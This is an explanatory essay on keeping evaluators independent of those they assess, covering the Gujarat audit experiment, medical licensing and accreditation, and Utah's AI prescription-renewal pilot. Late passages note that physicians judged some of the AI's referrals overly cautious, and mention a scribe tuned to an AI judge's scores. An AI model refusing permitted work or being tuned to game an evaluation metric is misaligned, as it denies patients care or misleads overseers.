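
### When a softer report pays

In most audit markets, the client can reward a mild report without a secret bribe, by openly hiring the same auditor again. Suppose an evaluator has a client worth $2 million in future fees. An adverse report carries a 30% chance of losing that client, an average cost of $600,000. A softened report keeps the client but carries a 5% chance of discovery, which would bring a $5 million penalty, an average cost of $250,000. The evaluator is therefore $350,000 better off on average if it softens the report.

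Softening stops paying when the chance of discovery, multiplied by $5 million, exceeds $600,000. That happens above 12%. In general:

break-even chance of discovery = (chance of losing the client × value of the client) / penalty

The table shows how the break-even point moves when one of these numbers changes.

| Situation | Average cost of an honest report | Softening pays until the chance of discovery passes |
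|---|---|---|
| Original example | $600,000 | 12% |
| The evaluator can pay only $2 million before going bankrupt | $600,000 | 30% |
| The client is worth $10 million | $3 million | 60% |
| A state agency assigns evaluators, which cuts the chance of losing the client to 2% | $40,000 | 0.8% |

A regulator could raise the chance of discovering a softened report by repeating some of the evaluator's tests. If it rechecked one report in five and had no other way to discover softening, it would have to catch more than 60% of the softened reports it rechecked to raise that chance above 12%. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the client has a much larger effect in this example, because it removes most of the evaluator's reason to soften the report.

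The example leaves out the value of a good reputation. If an evaluator's other clients hire it because buyers trust its reports, it loses business on top of the penalty when it is caught misreporting. But a reputation for leniency can also be valuable if the companies being evaluated hire the evaluator.

### Auditors who don't notice the drift

This arithmetic assumes that the evaluator knows the report is too soft. Max Bazerman, Don Moore and George Loewenstein, who study judgment and decision-making, think evaluators often don't know. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises their argument that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in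 which people valued a fictional company using the same information. Those acting as the seller's auditors valued it more highly than those acting as the buyer's.

This kind of drift requires some ambiguity. Suppose the clinic fails its yearly test if it makes more than ten errors. The testers find eight clear errors and six doubtful ones, such as a renewal that most physicians would have delayed by a week. A tester with no stake in the result might count three of the doubtful cases, which makes eleven errors and a fail. A tester who likes the clinic's staff and has heard their reasons for each decision might count only one, and pass the clinic with nine. She could defend each judgment and would sincerely believe she was unbiased.

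An evaluator who doesn't realise she is biased responds less to penalties than an auditor who weighs the risk of being caught, because she doesn't think there is anything to discover. Penalties may still lead her to keep better records or ask a colleague to check doubtful cases. Blinded review addresses the bias more directly, since a tester who doesn't know which clinic a record came from can't favour that clinic.

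A common remedy is to make auditors disclose who pays them, but this doesn't correct the auditor's judgment, and readers have to guess how far to discount the report. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), where people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when they had to disclose how they were paid. The people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this. Valuing a jar of coins is very different from auditing a hospital, and professional readers may be more sceptical. But readers who are sceptical enough to ignore a report learn nothing from it, which is roughly what had happened to the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

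### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays a private audit firm, whose staff are supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical degrees and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

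Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit system produced unreliable information, and the board reviewed most audits only as a formality. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Working with the board, the researchers selected 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the others with the old one. The new system, which ran for two years, had four parts:

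- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

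Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with what the chimneys and drains actually released in both groups. The table makes this comparison for airborne particles from boilers, using the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where an auditor might place an invented number to make a factory look compliant without attracting attention.

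| | Auditors' reports | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the particle limit, while the repeated readings showed that 59% were. Across all pollutants, 55.7% of the repeated readings were within the limits, compared with about 84.5% of the auditors' readings, a gap of 29 percentage points. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the particle limit than the repeated readings could justify.

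Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year (15 of 34 in the second year), and these firms reported violations more often when someone other than the factory assigned and paid them.

The experiment weakens any claim that auditors can't be impartial whatever their incentives, but it isn't a good test of unconscious bias. An auditor who writes down a number without measuring anything knows he is misreporting, and random assignment also broke up the relationships through which unconscious bias might develop. The experiment shows that changing incentives can greatly reduce blatant misreporting, but it provides much less evidence about testers who give a clinic the benefit of the doubt.

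Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (standard error 0.10). Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is somewhat fragile because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 0.5% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.14 standard deviations.

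The share of readings within the legal limits rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. The way the board penalized factories probably explains this. When its inspectors found a factory at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the resulting actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with less than 10% for factories up to 1.5 times over the limit. Truthful reports therefore gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to cut pollution, and an evaluator whose reports led to no penalties would probably have changed very little.

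About three factories in ten filed no audit in a given year, and the new system didn't change that. Some results suggest that these included especially dirty factories. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### Why nobody can credit one part of the package

Every factory in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues thought that 473 factories were too few to test the parts one by one, and they also argue that the parts depend on each other. If no one checked the work, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Repeated readings would be a weak deterrent if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor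 can't afford to take measurements if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill.

Two other results hint at what mattered. The pollution levels auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, after falling through the first year. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so something else that changed that season could have caused the rise. Also, shortly after the colleges repeated readings at one of an auditor's clients, that auditor's reports on factories under the old system became more accurate, apparently because the auditor realised that someone might check those reports too.

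The Gujarat experiment therefore does not prove that paying evaluators from a central fund works by itself, because it never tested central payment while companies still chose their evaluators. Duflo and colleagues also warn that two years may be too short to reveal all the problems, such as eventual collusion between the colleges and the auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted the findings in Indian government agencies and with the US Environmental Protection Agency.

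### More inspections, or better-chosen ones

During the audit experiment, the same researchers tested a change to the board's own inspections, which government staff carry out (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and required the board to allocate the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send inspectors.

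Factories in this group complied only slightly more than the others. The researchers think the extra visits were poorly targeted, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than those the board chose. When the board used its own judgment, it inspected half the factories less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Using a statistical model to separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of lost discretion, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, while the weak effect of the extra visits was measured directly in the experiment.

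Choosing the auditor at random seems to have helped, but many of the visits to randomly chosen factories were wasted. An evaluator needs the freedom to look where it expects trouble, as well as protection from the company it assesses. The clinic's evaluator, for example, could check the patients with failing kidneys first. A compromised inspector can use this freedom to avoid finding anything, but a small random sample alongside the targeted one would help to reveal that.

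### Inspecting clinics in Kenya

*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2023) reports a trial of inspection in health care itself, covering 1,348 public and private facilities in three Kenyan counties. The researchers divided the facilities into 273 local markets and assigned whole markets to the treatment or comparison group, because a clinic that improves or closes also affects its neighbours. In the treated markets, government inspectors scored each facility on a patient-safety checklist and returned to see whether it had improved. Facilities with poor scores faced deadlines and, in the worst cases, closure. In some treated markets, facilities also had to display their results to patients. In the comparison markets, inspections remained rare.

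Patient safety improved in both public and private facilities. Some patients moved from private to public ones, but people did not use less care overall or pay more for it out of pocket. These results counter the common objection that inspecting clinics in poor areas drives up prices or leaves people with nowhere to go.

The trial is valuable because most evidence on health inspections doesn't come from randomised experiments. But it compares regular inspection backed by penalties with hardly any inspection, and all the inspectors worked for the government. It therefore supports inspecting clinics but doesn't show how independent the inspectors need to be. Better compliance with a safety checklist also doesn't necessarily mean fewer infections or deaths.

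### Where evaluators are few

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. A pollution reading is also a fairly standard measurement that a second team can repeat a few days later. But there may be only a handful of organisations that can properly evaluate a hospital's unusual AI system or a company's most capable general models.

With three qualified evaluators, random assignment gives each a one-in-three chance of returning to the same developer next year, so each still has a reason to keep the developer's goodwill. Learning a complicated system is also expensive for a new team. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, as with financial auditors who have to learn a client's books. But a longer assignment gives more time for the side deals that worried Tirole, and for evaluators to become familiar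 enough with the developer to excuse doubtful errors. Nobody has tested what length of assignment best balances these concerns for AI.

Reputation may work better in a concentrated market, because a large evaluator with many clients has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but add that recent American history suggests reputation doesn't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

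Evaluators of AI models also depend on developers for access, and central payment doesn't change that. The Gujarat auditors needed to reach a drain and a chimney, but an evaluator of an AI model may need the developer's staff, internal records and unreleased versions of the model, which the developer can be helpful or slow in providing. Even if a state fund paid the whole fee, the evaluator would still have a reason to keep the developer happy. In the worked example, the $2 million at risk would be the value of early access instead of future fees. A reform that changes who pays for AI evaluation, as several proposals would, therefore also has to settle who grants access and on what terms.

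Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how nine auditing systems deal with such problems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Government bodies tended to do more of the work when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and the company's claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could do much of the rest under public oversight, through an appointed pool that matches them to tasks by expertise. Public money and industry fees would fund the pool.

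By their own rough estimate, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. They also note that public bodies can be slower and less flexible than private firms, and that publicly appointed auditors often have conflicts of interest from consulting work. Their study describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure how well the auditing works, so it is weaker evidence than a field experiment.

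Rechecking carries over to AI better than random assignment does. The Gujarat colleges had the skills to audit but never competed for these factories' business, and a university laboratory or government institute could recheck AI evaluations in the same way. A second team can retest the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. However, the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so their rechecks could expose an invented number but not a mistake in the method. If both teams used the same AI judge, an accuracy bonus would reward the evaluator for repeating the judge's mistakes.

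Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by David Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In the clinic, the state could slip a few records with known prescribing errors into the evaluator's sample. A regulator of general AI models could have the developer prepare a version with a hidden fault and submit it to the evaluator as the real one. An evaluator that failed to report the fault would be either unable or unwilling to find it, and either would be reason for the regulator to worry. The developer would have to keep the secret, though, and an evaluator that catches planted faults may still miss faults nobody knows about.

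## How medicine separates evaluators from clinicians and clinical AI

The new audit system in Gujarat stopped factories from choosing their auditors. Doctors can't choose who licenses them either, but American hospitals can choose who accredits them, and European makers of medical devices, including clinical AI, can choose who certifies their products. In all of these systems, evaluators get most of their money from the people or organisations they assess.

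| Evaluator | Whom it assesses, and against what | How often | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Medical Council (UK) | Doctors, against its guide to good practice | Every five years, with yearly appraisals | Doctors | Professional Standards Authority |
| Care Quality Commission (England) | Hospitals, clinics and care homes, against legal standards of care | Depends on risk | Mostly the organisations it inspects | Health ministers and Parliament |
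| State medical boards (US) | Physicians, against state law | Every one to three years in most states | Physicians | State governments and courts |
| Joint Commission (US) | Hospitals, against standards that Medicare has approved | At least every three years | Hospitals | Medicare |
| Notified bodies (EU) | Device makers, against EU device law | Yearly audits, with a new certificate at least every five years | Device makers | National authorities and the European Commission |

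### Doctors' licences

Every practising doctor in the UK needs a licence from the General Medical Council (GMC). Since December 2012, doctors have also had to *revalidate*, normally every five years, by showing that they are still fit to practise. Each doctor has a yearly appraisal, where she discusses evidence such as complaints, training, and feedback from patients and colleagues. At the end of the five years, a *responsible officer* recommends that the GMC renew her licence or put off the decision, or reports that she hasn't engaged with the process. The GMC then decides without examining her itself.

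The responsible officer is a senior doctor, usually the medical director of the organisation where the doctor being assessed works, so although the GMC is separate from the employer, most of its evidence comes through the employer. One advantage is that a medical director hears things a visiting examiner wouldn't, such as that the nurses have started double-checking one surgeon's drug charts. But the director may be inclined to think the problem minor if two surgical posts are already unfilled, or serious if they have quarrelled with the surgeon.

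The regulations that created responsible officers in 2010 partly address this. If an officer and a doctor have a real or apparent conflict of interest, the organisation must appoint a different officer for that doctor. This helps when the two have quarrelled, but not when the hospital is short of staff, because every senior manager there has the same reason to be lenient.

In the United States, state medical boards license physicians. To renew a license, a physician typically pays a fee, completes some hours of continuing education and makes a declaration about matters such as criminal convictions, but doesn't take an examination. State boards look closely at a physician's work mainly after someone complains. Private specialty boards test physicians periodically, but a physician can practise legally without their certificates.

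Most members of these boards are physicians, which gives them the knowledge to judge other physicians but also an interest in keeping out competitors. The US Supreme Court ruled on this problem in a 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board. The board, controlled by practising dentists, had told people who weren't dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. The court held that a board run by active members of the trade it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The same conflict could arise when a board of physicians judges whether an AI may do physicians' work.

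### Hospitals and their accreditors

A hospital in England can't choose its inspector. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) can inspect a hospital without notice and rate it on whether it is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. It can also restrict or close a service. Hospitals fund most of this work through compulsory fees, so they can't punish a harsh report by taking their business elsewhere. The CQC is less separate from the government. Ministers appoint its chair and are also responsible for the public hospitals it inspects, which is what US government auditors call a structural threat. The CQC has also had serious failures that its funding model doesn't explain.

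American hospitals have more choice about who inspects them. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must meet federal conditions. It can have state inspectors check them or pay a private accreditor whose approval Medicare accepts. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, a non-profit body that associations of hospitals and physicians founded in 1951. For decades its accreditation counted automatically, because Congress had written it into the Medicare law. A 2008 law requires the Joint Commission to apply to Medicare for approval, as its competitors do, and the approval lasts at most six years.

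Joint Commission surveyors arrive unannounced, but a hospital that finds them too strict can move to another accreditor at the end of its contract. Medicare's main protection against lenient accreditors is the *look-behind inspection*, in which state inspectors visit a sample of hospitals, usually within 60 days of the accreditor's survey. Medicare then counts how often the inspectors find a serious problem that the accreditor missed.

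This resembles the repeated readings in Gujarat, but comparing two inspections is less exact. A hospital can get better or worse in 60 days, and two teams can see different wards and patients. As in Gujarat, a second team that applies the same criteria can't expose a flaw in those criteria.

The deterrent also depends on how many hospitals the state inspectors revisit. Suppose they revisit three in every hundred and catch 80% of the problems that the accreditor played down. A softened report would have a 2.4% chance of being discovered. In the earlier example, where an honest report cost the evaluator $600,000 on average, softening would pay unless the penalty exceeded $25 million. Losing Medicare's approval would cost a large accreditor more than that. But Medicare would then have to find another way to inspect thousands of hospitals, so the accreditor may doubt that Medicare would withdraw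 its approval.

### Accreditors that also sell advice

Some accreditors, or companies affiliated with them, also sell consulting to hospitals, which creates a potential conflict of interest. The Joint Commission has such an affiliate, and has long said that a firewall keeps the consultants' work from its surveyors. If a hospital has paid $200,000 for advice on preventing infections and its infection control is still poor, a bad report from the accreditor would suggest that the advice had failed.

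In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare proposed to bar accreditors from selling consulting to a hospital before its first survey, in the 12 months before any later survey, or in response to a complaint. Surveyors with a recent tie to a hospital could not take part in its survey. The agency also wanted its own representatives to watch some surveys as they took place. That would solve the problem of the 60-day gap, although surveyors who know that Medicare is watching will probably be more careful than usual.

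The proposal would have reduced the conflict of interest without ending it. Hospitals are surveyed every three years, so an accreditor could still have sold advice to the same hospital for about two of those years. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce, but hospitals would lose advisers who know the standards unusually well and sometimes make hospitals safer. A compromise would be to let accreditors advise only hospitals that another body accredits.

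Medicare had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. The Medicare statute normally allows three years to finalize a proposed rule, and that period ends in February 2027.

### Notified bodies and AI in medical devices

To sell the clinic's renewal software in the European Union as a medical device, its vendor would probably need a certificate from a *notified body*. This is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally requires such an assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

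The maker chooses the notified body and pays it, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors before the reform. The regulation has detailed rules meant to offset this. A notified body can't have helped to design or sell the device, and can't offer the maker consulting that would compromise its judgment. It has to publish its standard fees, and its assessors' pay can't depend on how many assessments they do or how those turn out. A maker can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and has to declare any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused, which makes it harder to keep applying until one approves.

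These rules protect the individual assessor from commercial pressure better than they protect the firm. An assessor on a fixed salary gains nothing directly from passing the renewal software, but her employer still loses a client if the vendor moves to another notified body for its next product. National authorities monitor the notified bodies, and assessors from the European Commission and other countries take part in their initial approval, which limits how far a national authority can favour a company in its own country.

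The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for makers of AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Makers will have to show, for example, that their data are suitable and that people can oversee the system properly, which includes being aware of automation bias. In most cases, the same notified body can check compliance with the AI Act and medical device law together.

The AI Act would also strengthen the notified body's technical independence. Device law already allows it to ask for further tests, but much of its work is reviewing evidence the maker produced. The AI Act gives it access to the data used to train and test the system, and lets it run its own tests if the maker's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. An evaluator with these powers could discover that a vendor had trained its renewal software on very few patients with failing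 kidneys, and then write test cases to see whether that mattered.

These duties were due to apply to AI in devices from August 2027, but a 2026 amendment delayed them until August 2028. The delay gives makers and notified bodies time to prepare, and a notified body would gain little from access to a model if none of its staff were qualified to examine it. However, the assessment of an AI device will depend more on what its maker chooses to show for another year.

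### Assurance laboratories

American hospitals often have little published evidence about the AI they buy. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, cite a review of 1,012 public summaries of AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) list. The summaries scored an average of 3.3 out of 17 for transparency. Another study found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. Only 41 of those 505 had a prospective study (one that follows patients forward from the start), and only 12 had a randomised one. Some makers may have done better studies, but hospitals can't rely on them if they were never reported.

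In December 2023, a group that included leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, proposed a national network of *assurance laboratories* to test clinical AI on patient data that the developer hadn't used. Large health systems are obvious candidates to run the laboratories because they have hospital records and the clinicians to interpret them.

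The dispute arises because some of those health systems also develop their own AI, invest in companies that sell it, or buy it from the developers they would be testing. Suppose a university hospital has built a program to predict sepsis and also runs the laboratory that tests a start-up's rival program. The hospital has a reason to mark the rival down, and the start-up would have to show its product to a competitor. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected to giving such a role to organisations with a stake in the market. The coalition's draft rules required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest, but the coin-jar experiment suggested that disclosure alone may not help much. In 2025, health officials in the new administration distanced themselves from the coalition.

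A sensible rule would bar a laboratory from testing any product that competes with its owner's products or in which its owner has invested. But only a few health systems have enough data to test products well, and most of them have commercial ties, so a strict rule might leave nobody to test some products. Using data from several hospitals would help with both problems, because no single owner would control the result and the patients would be more varied.

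In joint guidance issued in September 2025, the Joint Commission and the coalition asked hospitals to set up a governance structure for AI, monitor its quality after installation, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. They also planned a voluntary certification, which would assess how a hospital manages AI, not whether a given product works. The guidance is not a condition of accreditation, but the Joint Commission's surveyors already visit thousands of hospitals, so it could turn the advice into a requirement faster than a new agency could be set up.

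Liu and Liu point out that even a completely independent laboratory can't settle every question. It can measure how many dangerous renewals a system approves and how many safe ones it refuses, but deciding how many errors of each kind patients should have to accept is a value judgment. They call a choice like this an "unclaimed decision" when nobody takes responsibility for justifying it to the public. One remedy they propose is to let a named person outside the team using the AI trigger a review under conditions fixed in advance. They acknowledge that their proposals still need testing. The question of who could force a review became important in Utah.

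### Licensing AI like a clinician

Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed in 2025 that clinical AI be regulated more like a doctor than a device, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health-policy institute where Bressman is a senior fellow. They argue that the FDA's approach suits products that come from one manufacturer and do one narrow task. A general AI system can do many tasks, and one company may build the model while others adapt and extend it.

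Under their proposal, an AI would first have to pass tests of specific skills, the equivalent of board examinations. It would then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as a newly qualified doctor does in residency. Its licence would state which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Every year it would take an updated set of tests, and the licensing board would review reports of its performance with real patients. The board could put an AI on probation, require changes or revoke its licence, and a public database would list AI systems that had been disciplined.

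Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar framework in April 2026 for AI that works with little or no supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how it might apply to a rural health centre that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would have to match or beat the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. That licence would expire after a year or two.

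The two proposals differ on who should be in charge. Bressman and his co-authors would prefer a federal licensing board, but state medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline. Bergman and his co-authors want a new federal office whose certification would bind the states. Developers would fund the office through fees, as they do for much of the FDA's work. This improves on the EU's arrangement in one respect, because a developer that disliked the office's decision couldn't hire a more lenient certifier. The office might still be reluctant to antagonise the industry that funds it.

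The examination is probably the weakest part of these proposals. Language models were already passing medical licensing questions in 2023, so a regulator can learn little from a pass about which of today's models can safely treat patients. Examiners also can't infer as much from an AI's correct answers as from a person's. A physician who answers hard questions about blood thinners will almost certainly realise that a patient who mentions black stools may be bleeding, but an AI can do well on the hard questions and still have odd gaps elsewhere.

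The supervised period is more useful, because it tests the AI in the place where it will work. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, to show that good vendor results don't guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. But a supervised period has the weaknesses of any operational review. If the supervising clinicians see the AI's answer first, they will probably accept some of its mistakes, and those mistakes will count in favour of granting the licence.

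Licensing an AI also differs from licensing a doctor in that many clinics use copies of the same system. A physician who misunderstands a drug interaction puts her own patients at risk, but the same error in a licensed AI affects every clinic that uses it at once. This makes a mistaken licence much more dangerous, but it also makes testing more efficient, because an evaluator can test one copy and learn about all of them. Annual tests make sense for people, who change slowly and find exams a burden. Retesting after every significant update would suit an AI better, because it can change overnight and be retested the same day.

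### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI do a clinician's job, and its Doctronic pilot has become a test of who should judge whether the AI is ready. In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can try out AI under its supervision. The programme's purposes under the Utah Code include both studying the risks of AI and encouraging its responsible deployment. The office that approved the Doctronic pilot is therefore also responsible for judging whether the approval was a good idea, which US government auditors would call a self-review threat.

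The case for the pilot is that patients also come to harm when they can't get their medicines. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, notes that clinician shortages and the cost of care can make renewals hard to get. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Even if these vendor figures are much too high, a refused or delayed renewal can still hurt someone.

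The evidence before launch came largely from the company, Doctronic, which said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The comparison used 500 urgent-care visits by video or telephone, and the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them. Diagnosing and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

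The company also supplies most of the evidence during the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lasts 12 months and incorporates a safety protocol that Doctronic proposed. Each month the company must report how many renewals its AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what its own physicians have noticed. It must also report complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The state can ask for more information and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

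That last power is stronger than most regulators have, but the state can use it only if it learns of a problem. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is encouraging, but some incidents could go unreported. If a hospital treated a patient for a bleeding ulcer, it might not know that an AI had renewed the patient's blood thinner, and Doctronic might never find out about the ulcer.

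#### The planned end of case-by-case review

In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal. In the second, the AI is to issue renewals itself, and physicians will review them soon afterwards. In the third, physicians will review only a random sample. Accounts of the second phase differ. The state has described a review of every prescription, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases.

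Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month in the second phase and five of them are dangerous. If physicians check every renewal, they will see all five, although some patients may already have taken the drug. If they check a random 10%, there is about a 59% chance that they will see none of them.

The first phase, at 250 patients, is also too small to reliably find rare faults. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 200, there is a 29% chance that it will make none in 250 renewals. The physicians could then correctly agree with it every time, and the state would still move a faulty system to the next phase.

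#### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, explained the pilot to the state's medical board in March 2026. On 20 April, eleven of the board's fourteen members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) sent a letter in the board's name. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and strongly recommended that the state suspend it immediately, pending further discussion. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

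The state refused the next day. Boyd and the head of the state's licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that sending a letter outside a public meeting bypassed the state's open-meetings law. They invited the board to review data from the pilot and comment on future proposals.

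The state had a good argument against suspension in April, because stopping the pilot would not have spared any patient an unreviewed renewal. That argument was weaker against the board's concern about what would happen later. The board could also point out that nobody with its expertise and legal standing had a vote. But its members belong to professions whose work the AI might replace, the kind of interest that troubled the Supreme Court in the dentists' case. The AI office had an interest in its own programme's success, though the state said it had no financial stake in any company. Utah could have asked someone with neither interest to set the conditions for moving to the next phase.

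Other organisations also objected to the planned phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) wrote that agreement rates between the AI and its physician reviewers don't by themselves establish that the AI is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

Federal regulators have not provided a second check. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA signalled it didn't plan to intervene, even though federal law, like state law, doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah can waive only its own rules. Medicare oversees the organizations that accredit American hospitals, but Utah's AI office has no equivalent overseer for this pilot.

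#### What the first results can and can't establish

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests. The first physician would accept about 655 of those recommendations, the second would accept about 43 more, and neither would accept the remaining 22 or so.

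The 97% figure is based on a lenient standard, because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepts it. If the first physician spots a real danger and the second misses it, the case still counts as a success. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, so a gap in that information could mislead them both.

The AI passed the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This may well help patients waiting for their medicines. But as with the scribe whose team tuned it to an AI judge's scores, the agreement rate will rise whether or not the extra renewals are safe.

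The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, addresses the missing-information problem by examining whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing electronic record from an in-person provider. It compares the benefits of access with the information clinicians nationwide usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since many physicians also renew prescriptions without a complete record. But it sets the standard at what a physician would have known, and an AI that misses the ulcer while meeting that standard will repeat the mistake with every similar patient.

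#### How the dispute has turned out

The medical board failed to get the pilot suspended, but seven months after the launch it was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that by then the AI office had started an independent review of the results and set up a joint working group with the board. These steps gave the board some of the influence it had wanted from the start.

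In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, covering acne prescriptions, routine prescription renewals, and exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems, including those after childbirth. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review. In the acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, the AI will also start new prescriptions, though only for treatments applied to the skin.

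ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the medical board was involved before launch this time, and that practising physicians and dermatologists from outside the company reviewed the design. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the safeguards. Two physicians independently review every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient gets it. To move to the next stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

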